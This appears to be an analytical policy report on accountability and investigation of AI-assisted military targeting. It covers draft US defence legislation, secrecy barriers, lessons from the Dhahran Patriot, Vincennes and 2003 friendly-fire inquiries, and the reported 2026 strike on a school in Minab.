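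Section 4(c)(3) requires that the accountable decision-maker have access to the information needed to understand the basis of significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". A second qualification, "as appropriate to the application", also applies. The meaning of "basis" is unclear too. If it means the sources, such as the images and intercepts behind an entry on a target list, a developer can usually build software that displays them. If it means the computation that turned those sources into a recommendation, feasibility depends on research that is far from finished, and a contractor could truthfully reply that no full explanation exists. The bill would be stronger if it treated sources and computation separately and dropped the feasibility qualification for sources.

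The clause also serves the person making the decision. It gives investigators and the people harmed no access, though they could benefit if the system saved what it showed the commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one accountable person for each AI-assisted engagement, whereas Gillibrand would accept a chain of decision-makers. A chain better reflects how armed forces work, but everyone in it can blame someone else.

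Her bill has its own reporting duty for companies that supply the most capable models. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights or tampered training data, and seven days to report newly found vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. The bill does not list ordinary misidentifications. A company would have to report one only if somebody judged that the behaviour behind it posed a significant risk to national security or military operations, or if the secretary decided it warranted notice.

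### What had become law by December 2026

The House passed its version of the NDAA in July on a nearly party-line vote (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). That version still included the AI incident programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but MeriTalk's summary does not make clear whether it also included section 1513. A week before the House vote, Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).

 

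In early December negotiators were still working on a compromise. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reported that lawmakers expected to attach it to a stopgap funding bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards such a package on 3 December and said that the text might come out that weekend. As of 4 December 2026, the provisions for fiscal 2026 were law, but the proposals for 2027 were not. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

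| Rule | Standing | Record | Explanation | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Policy | Of data, design and methods | "Appropriate understanding" for staff | Personnel in general |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy on autonomous weapons | Of senior approval | Only through the 2020 principles | Commanders and operators |
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | Investigation, in no set form | No | Whoever committed a war crime |
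| British policy | Policy | Audit of the system or its outputs | Enough for those accountable | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Review procedures | "Appropriately understandable" | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Law, but not for military use | None for military use | None for military use | None for military use |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 | Law | Notice of waivers | No | No |
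| Section 1501, fiscal 2027 | Proposal | Incident reports, access to logs | No | One official to handle reports |
| Section 1513, fiscal 2027 | Proposal | Left to the secretary | No | Left to the secretary |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposal | Logs fit for an investigation | For the decision-maker, if feasible | A person or a chain |

### The double black box

Even a good record-keeping rule helps only the people allowed to see the records. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national-security lawyer, describes national-security decisions as a black box to the public, which sees a strike or an arrest but not the reasoning behind it. When officials rely on AI, they add a second black box inside the first, because they themselves may not understand how the system reached its output.

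Democracies usually have a few trusted people, such as members of an intelligence committee, judges or inspectors general, inspect secret programmes on the public's behalf. These overseers ask officials to explain their decisions. When a decision relied on an AI system, an official may answer frankly and still not know why the software ranked one building above another. Secrecy also excludes outside researchers, who are best placed to find out. They discover many flaws in commercial models by trying them, which they cannot do with a classified system.

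Human judgment is arguably opaque too, since an analyst's hunch leaves no trace that anyone can inspect. Software is easier to examine in one respect, because an engineer can rerun it, but the model and inputs needed to do so are usually secret. For many failures, secrecy may therefore be a greater obstacle than the opacity of the model itself, and governments can lift that secrecy without any advance in computer science.

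### Classification, privilege and trade secrets

Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, US officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, but not to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. The agency that made the error normally applies this rule to its own records. To see those records, an investigator needs both a security clearance and an official task that requires them. When software combines a satellite image with an intercepted call, the combined picture takes on the classification of its most secret part, so an investigator may have permission to see the image but not the screen the commander saw.

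Courts can order the government to produce evidence, but the state secrets privilege allows it to refuse when disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), concerned an accident report. A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the Air Force's report. The Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold it, although no judge had read it. Half a century later, a daughter of one of the dead obtained the declassified report. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields, and contained little information about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and lost, because an appeals court accepted that details of how a B-29 worked could have been sensitive at the time.

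The state secrets privilege does not always end a case. The government invoked it in Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit, and her trial went ahead with parts of it closed to the public. Families of people killed in a strike abroad rarely get to trial. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits negligence suits against the United States, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims from combat in wartime.

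A company that supplies a model has its own secrets, including the weights and the training data. US public records law exempts confidential business information, which keeps such material from journalists and families. The government's access depends mostly on its contracts. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the House and Senate versions both make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government use a contractor's technical data for its own purposes and share the data with others who work for it, which could include an outside expert on an inquiry. According to Field, the Senate version defines them more narrowly and does not address how they would reach subcontractors and commercial suppliers. This gap could matter a good deal, because a company that builds a targeting platform often buys the language model from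 another company. A right to use data also helps little if the contract never required the company to hand the data over.

The armed forces have had a similar dispute over repairs, because they want more freedom to fix equipment themselves. Both chambers of Congress put reforms into their bills, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted the reforms would survive into the final act.

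### What Congress can see

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but the executive branch controls much of the information they receive. It briefs only certain committees, and sometimes only their leaders, on its most closely held programmes. Few of the members it briefs have staff who are both cleared for the programme and able to examine a machine-learning system.

In November 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, President Trump made it harder for Congress to get information from contractors. He ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House counsel had already told agencies to get approval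 before agreeing to appear before Congress. IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* (2026) explains that the order allows some disclosures, but contractors must give notice even when Congress requests unprivileged material. A company that disobeys can lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

If a committee asked Palantir for Maven's records of a strike, the company would now have to tell the White House first. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, cited by IBTimes UK, points out that a contractor could also face contempt proceedings if it defied a valid subpoena without a lawful claim of privilege. No court has ruled on the order that requires this notice. Until one does, a contractor has more to lose by offending its largest customer than by delaying its response to a committee.

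### Finding facts and assigning blame

Silence among the people involved can hinder an investigation, as can secrecy towards outsiders. Military aviation has a long-standing way of dealing with that silence. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds two investigations. A safety board works quickly to prevent the next accident and can promise witnesses confidentiality, so that the Air Force will not use their statements to discipline them. A separate accident board then gathers evidence for the public, lawsuits and possible discipline. It receives factual material, such as flight recordings and maintenance records, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's deliberations, and it must interview witnesses itself. By statute, an accident investigator's opinion about the cause cannot serve as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the crash.

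The Air Force keeps candid testimony secret because a mechanic who expects punishment will not volunteer that he skipped a check, and if he keeps quiet, other crews may die of the same fault. But this secrecy also means that the best explanation may stay inside the Air Force. Bereaved families get the accident board's report, which may rest on less candid testimony.

Investigations of strikes usually don't separate fact-finding from discipline. In the US Army, a commander typically appoints an officer who establishes the facts and may recommend discipline in the same report. Anyone suspected of an offence has a right to silence, so an analyst who knows that nobody opened the source imagery has good reason not to mention it, and an inquiry into the software alone would miss it. An inquiry that looks for a culprit may also stop once it finds one, leaving the stale database and the misleading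 display in place for the next analyst.

Section 1501 follows part of the aviation model, but protects people less firmly than aviation protects air crews. It calls for "non-punitive reporting" and bars retaliation against people who report an AI incident in good faith, but it covers only adverse action "on the basis of that report alone". An analyst who reported her own careless mistake could not be punished for reporting it, but she might be punished for the carelessness, and nothing in the section prevents a disciplinary inquiry from using her report.

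The air-crash model can be transferred only so far. Most victims of a military air crash belong to the service that investigates it, so that service has a strong interest in the truth. After a mistaken strike, the dead are often foreign civilians, and confidentiality for those who killed them can look like impunity. States also cannot waive their duty to prosecute war crimes. Two parallel inquiries would partly meet both concerns if both received the logs, model versions and other physical evidence, and the safety inquiry withheld only the candid statements.

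### An independent investigator

The Pentagon buys AI systems, uses them and investigates their failures. Congress rejected such an arrangement for civil transport in 1974, when it separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from the Department of Transportation because the board might have to criticise the department's rules. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, but no such body exists for military AI.

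A permanent outside body would offer expertise as well as independence. Any single command will see few serious AI failures, and an officer appointed to investigate one may never have examined a machine-learning system before. A permanent body could employ specialists and compare cases across the services, which would help it discover when apparently unrelated errors came from the same outdated database. Its findings would also carry more weight abroad than a military's account of its own strike. If the body had a duty to publish at least a summary, the public would have some account of what happened even when a government withheld its own report, as with the one on Minab.

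The security objections are serious. A published explanation of why a system mistook a school bus for a missile launcher would help an enemy disguise a launcher as a school bus. Allies share intelligence on condition that nobody passes it on without their consent, and they may share less if a new institution can read it. Every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Commanders may also hesitate in battle if they expect outsiders to scrutinize each decision afterwards, although military lawyers and superiors can already do that.

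Most of these objections are to publication, and a body can investigate in secret and publish little. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has worked in roughly this way since Congress created it in 1988. Its staff have access to nuclear-weapons secrets, and it issues public recommendations on safety at the sites where the government makes and maintains warheads. However, it deals with industrial plants in peacetime, not wartime operations.

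The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed to trace these errors and has broad powers to demand documents. But the secretary of defence can stop an investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security, though Congress must then be told. AI-assisted targeting involves both operational plans and intelligence. Investigators also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose security-cleared staff had examined secret surveillance programmes and published reports on them. This left the board with too few members to open new investigations.

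## How the causes of earlier military computer failures were found

Military investigators had to explain wrong computer outputs long before weapons contained trained models. Three of their inquiries, all into American air-defence systems, left enough public evidence to follow the investigators' reasoning. Engineers had written the rules in these systems by hand, so the inquiries suggest what tracing can achieve under favourable conditions.

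### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriot missiles guarded the nearby air base but never fired. A congressional subcommittee asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), whether software was to blame. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

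When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next. It then processed only the radar echoes from that area, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. The clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the software multiplied that number by 0.1 to get seconds.

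A computer that works in binary cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The digits run 0.000110011001100... without end, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. GAO did not print the stored value, but its results match a number cut off 23 places after the binary point. The rest is multiplication:

- Error per tenth of a second: 0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
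- Tenths of a second in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Accumulated error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds
- Shift of the range gate at 2,000 metres per second: about 687 metres

GAO gave the same figures of 0.3433 seconds and 687 metres. These figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO quoted for a Scud. At the quoted speed, the shift would be about 575 metres, and the radar would still have looked in the wrong place.

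The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks earlier. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, when the system loses its target. GAO made this calculation, but the Army had not, and Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long.

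Army officials released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Alpha Battery, at the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the software tape took two more days to reach the battery.

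GAO staff checked the Army's explanation by examining the programs and the machine instructions that caused the error, and by redoing the key calculations behind the correction. No recorder had captured what Alpha Battery's computer did that night, but the conversion rule and the running time were enough to work it out. They explain why the battery did not engage the Scud, but not whether a Patriot would have destroyed it. The vague warning and the missing restart were also but-for causes of the failure to engage, and a more specific warning would have been the easiest remedy.

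### The tapes and the crew of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and displays them to the crew, had recorded its radar and identification data on magnetic tape. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared this data with what the crew remembered.

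| | Recorded data | What crew members remembered or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 202 to 211 degrees, inside the civil air corridor | Apparently manoeuvring into an attack position |
| Altitude 15 nautical miles away | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, according to one controller |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet; some said it was descending |
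| Speed near launch | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Code 6760 in Mode III, which all aircraft can use | Code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and code 6675 in Mode III |

Fogarty could explain some of these differences. The officer in charge of identification had aimed his equipment at the airfield when the Airbus took off and left it pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground. One man correctly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through it 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling towards the sea.

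The reports of a descent were harder to explain. Fogarty thought that the man who made them might have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing, or that others had mistaken his range readings for altitudes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of what is happening unconsciously distort evidence that doesn't fit. Investigators could not determine from the tapes which explanation was right, nor could they recover what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

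Without the tapes, the crew's account might have gone uncorrected. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the plane had been diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. The speed he gave is consistent with the crew's mistaken figure of 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour.

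Senior officers disagreed about the cause even after the facts were established. Fogarty found no negligence and judged that the captain, Will Rogers, had acted prudently given what he was told. But he added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He censured the air-warfare adviser who had passed it on without checking his screen. Crowe considered it unlikely that this one report had been decisive and recommended dropping the censure, and the secretary of defence agreed. Investigators could tell from the tapes that the report was false, but not what Rogers would have done without it.

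The frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. The same information could evidently support the right conclusion, but the comparison is only partial because the Sides was 18 miles away and not in a gunfight.

Critics dispute the psychological explanation. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024, Texas National Security Review) cites later studies that blame information overload and unwieldy displays. Aegis gives each aircraft it tracks a number, and it changed the airliner's from 4474 to 4131 and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft. One theory is that crew members who still asked for 4474 might have received data about the wrong plane.

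Fogarty's timeline gives this theory some support. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The track was an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that crew members later remembered. However, it was at 11,900 feet, so this brief look does not explain the low altitudes. Fogarty had ruled out another kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that finding does not rule out confusion over the old number.

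### Friendly fire from Patriot batteries

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots failed in the opposite way, by firing when they should not have. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and about a week later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his plane.

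The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, found several shortfalls. The Patriots' software classified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. Mode IV, the system for telling friend from foe, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries exchanged little information with other radars, so crews could not easily check what their own radar showed. The batteries also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

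Automatic operation made sense against heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for thought. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries on the ground, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, the Board estimated. At that scale, even a very low rate of misidentification can be deadly. The factors also made one another worse. A wrong classification does less harm if the aircraft identifies itself or, failing that, if the crew has the time and training to doubt the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry that Ding quotes.

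The Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Its public summary does not explain which shortfalls mattered in which incident, and the full report is classified. Ding identifies one difference that the summary omits. In the F/A-18C incident, Patriot radars close to one another tracked the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado incident, so the two shootdowns need separate explanations even though they look like the same mistake.

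### Whether procurement prepared the accidents

The Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Mode IV. Ding attributes this to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors traditionally followed the "waterfall" model, in which they settled the requirements, then designed, wrote, tested and delivered the system in that order. Its future operators had little say until the end, when changing the design was expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, leaves hazards undiscovered until the system is in use, and makes known hazards hard to remove.

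His best example is the Vincennes shootdown. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the ship's Aegis system, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his superiors rejected the idea, so operators had to work it out in combat by comparing successive altitude readings. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. Congressional auditors also found serious limits in how the Navy tested Aegis. They had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so their criticism was not based on hindsight.

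Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended that its large screens be able to show altitude. Crowe also wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding notes that the investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Investigators who start from the aircraft's takeoff will usually trace the failure to the crew.

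Ding presents his account as adding to two older theories. One is that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and the other is that experienced, well-run organisations can prevent them. Both mostly concern what happens after the armed forces start using a system. For the 2003 shootdowns, Ding cites two Army researchers who traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

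Ding's argument is more convincing about missed opportunities than about causes. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found poorly defined requirements and flawed testing across defence software, but linked them to delays, higher costs and weak performance. To show that the waterfall model makes accidents more likely, Ding would need accident rates for systems built in different ways. As a contrast, he cites a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift. An Air Force software unit developed the tool with constant feedback from users and repaired it within 12 hours when it was overloaded. He acknowledges that this was a single mission.

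Dhahran also fits the theory only in part. If the developers had known how long crews ran their batteries, they would have taken the clock error more seriously. But the project office released a correction five days after it received the Israeli data, and then took ten days to get it to Dhahran. On the Vincennes, a climb indicator might have helped, but the crew also overlooked rising altitude figures already on their consoles.

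### Software defects and learned errors

The Dhahran investigators did not need a recording because they could read the software's rules. The recording mattered more for the Vincennes because the main errors arose in how the crew interacted with their screens. Repeatable tests helped investigators examine the machines but not the captain's decision. The Patriot system used in 2003 also ran on rules that people had written, but investigators lacked the data to determine the exact causes.

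An armed force can record the inputs and outputs of a trained neural network. It can also repeat a test on the same model if it has kept the model and everything the model received. But the network has no set of readable rules, because its weights determine its output, as written instructions did in the Patriot.

A software defect is a departure from what the programmers intended. After 100 hours, the Patriot's clock should have given 360,000 seconds, but it gave about 359,999.66. Because engineers knew the correct value, they could find the instruction that caused the error. When a neural network labels a clinic as a barracks, however, every multiplication may be correct. The error lies in what the network learned, and no single weight has a correct value that an engineer could check it against.

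This also makes it harder to predict the next failure. Anyone who knew that the shift was 20 per cent at eight hours could calculate when a Patriot would lose its target. Engineers cannot calculate from one mislabelled clinic which other buildings the network will get wrong, so they have to try many examples. Repairs are less certain too. GAO could check the Patriot correction by calculation, but retraining a network may fix one error and introduce others, which tests will reveal only if somebody thought to include the right cases.

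Much of an AI decision-support system is still ordinary software, such as clocks, database queries and conversions between map coordinates. A defect in any of these can give a sound model the wrong input. Investigators should check this software before they look for a learned error, because they can find and prove such a defect with the methods that worked at Dhahran.

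## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest known American mistake of the war with Iran seems to have begun with an uncorrected database entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to prepare strikes, so people soon asked whether AI had chosen the school.

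The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. Some parents were still on their way when the missiles struck.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, after months of reviewing public information. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all, but other accounts treat 168 as the total.

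American figures vary too. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, told the House of Representatives that at least 156 civilians had died, including 120 schoolchildren and an unborn child, according to Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026). *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) puts the death toll at 165, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts it at 175 or more. The Airwars count is the best documented because it is based on identified people.

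### The links in the chain

Officials have confirmed very little on the record. The New Indian Express cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, as saying that AI helped personnel process large amounts of information while humans decided what to attack. The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating the strike. Almost everything else comes from public images or anonymous officials.

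| Link | Standing |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from a naval compound | Visible in satellite images; no official confirmation |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019, in a tool without a connection to the target database | Reported from unnamed officials |
| The target database still listed a military facility | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Reported from unnamed officials |
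| The site passed through Maven | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Maven itself proposed the site or raised its rank | Unknown |
| Several people reviewed the target | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Someone carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind it | Unknown |
| US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Widely reported; official totals cover longer periods |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one | Reported from unnamed officials |
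| AI supported the campaign and people made the final decisions | Officially confirmed |

The school building once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

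At least one American analyst logged the changes as early as 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. But the analyst's remarks went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies targeting information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, so in February 2026 the entry still described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

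Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but the pitch and painted walls were already visible from above in 2018. If both dates are right, the planners had a picture that showed a school, and nobody looked at it closely enough to doubt the label. The image would settle this if the Pentagon released it.

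Planners may also have had a more direct warning. Cohen's sources said that critical databases showed users warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. This seems to conflict with The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, in which confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Both accounts can be true if the warnings covered many targets at once, or if the commanders who saw them never told the people reviewing this one. A log of who saw which warning about the site would show what happened.

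Planners loaded the site into Maven with the other candidates, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

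The next step is traditionally for imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders to examine the target before a strike. Albergotti's sources thought that the compound was a deliberate target, one that planners select well in advance, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

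A series of reviews gives strong protection only if the reviews are independent. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a mislabelled building. If they check separately, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one earlier check of the database entry, and that check also has an even chance of catching the error, the chance of a miss is 50 per cent however many reviewers sign.

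The number of targets left little time for checks. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and planners had only days to assess them because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school site. Bloomberg's sources attributed the lack of review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

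### The withheld report

The US armed forces assess the results of an important strike in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. According to Cohen, they indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage. One US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced it because the inquiry had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database with the wrong entry. Other sources said both inquiries could have gone ahead at once.

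A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and submitted findings in April, which Central Command has held on to since. The US official said the command needed to look further into failures that went back years, while Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran apparently could not use the interviews to avoid another mistake, whereas the Air Force does use the confidential testimony given to its safety boards for this purpose.

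Lawmakers have asked for answers since March, when 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported that senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand on 13 July, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent a further letter on 8 October. Some Republicans are also dissatisfied, including Senator Mike Rounds, who told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

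In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit it within 30 days of completion, but that deadline has little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing. House Republicans blocked Massie's attempt in November to impeach Hegseth, partly over the school, according to CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026). On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, noted that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed. The report still appeared to be unpublished on 4 December 2026. By contrast, after a drone strike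 killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, but conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran was more definite. In September it found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime, though this is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission judged that the school was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that in its view "went beyond negligence". International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians.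 The database warnings could therefore matter a great deal, because a commander who knew that the intelligence on this site was old and approved the strike anyway took a known risk, whereas one who saw only a label with no sign of doubt may have made an honest mistake.

### Competing explanations

Commentators and officials have blamed different links in this chain. The but-for test gives a way to compare their explanations.

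Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said in March that humans were to blame, not AI. They said people had spent years building target lists and had either missed the school or failed to enter it. The case against the humans is strong. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list, so the stale label was very probably a but-for cause. With a correct label, no one would have aimed at the classrooms, though planners might still have attacked the rest of the compound, less than 100 yards away, and pupils might have been hurt.

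AI may still have played a part. If the site made the first day's list only because Maven ranked it highly, the software was also a but-for cause. Maven's records for this target would show whether that happened. Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information than people can. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are a reason to test Albergotti's claim before relying on it, but they do not refute it, because identifying an object differs from noticing that a barracks has become a school.

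Bloomberg's sources inside the investigation partly blame over-reliance on AI. If staff had not expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, they might have compared recent images or searched for the site online, and either step would probably have revealed the school. But they might still have run out of time or trusted the label as earlier reviewers had. The investigators' interviews could show which checks staff skipped and why, and a log of the files staff opened would help test their memories.

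Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The function has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Running it on the data that Maven held in February would show whether it could have flagged the school before the strike.

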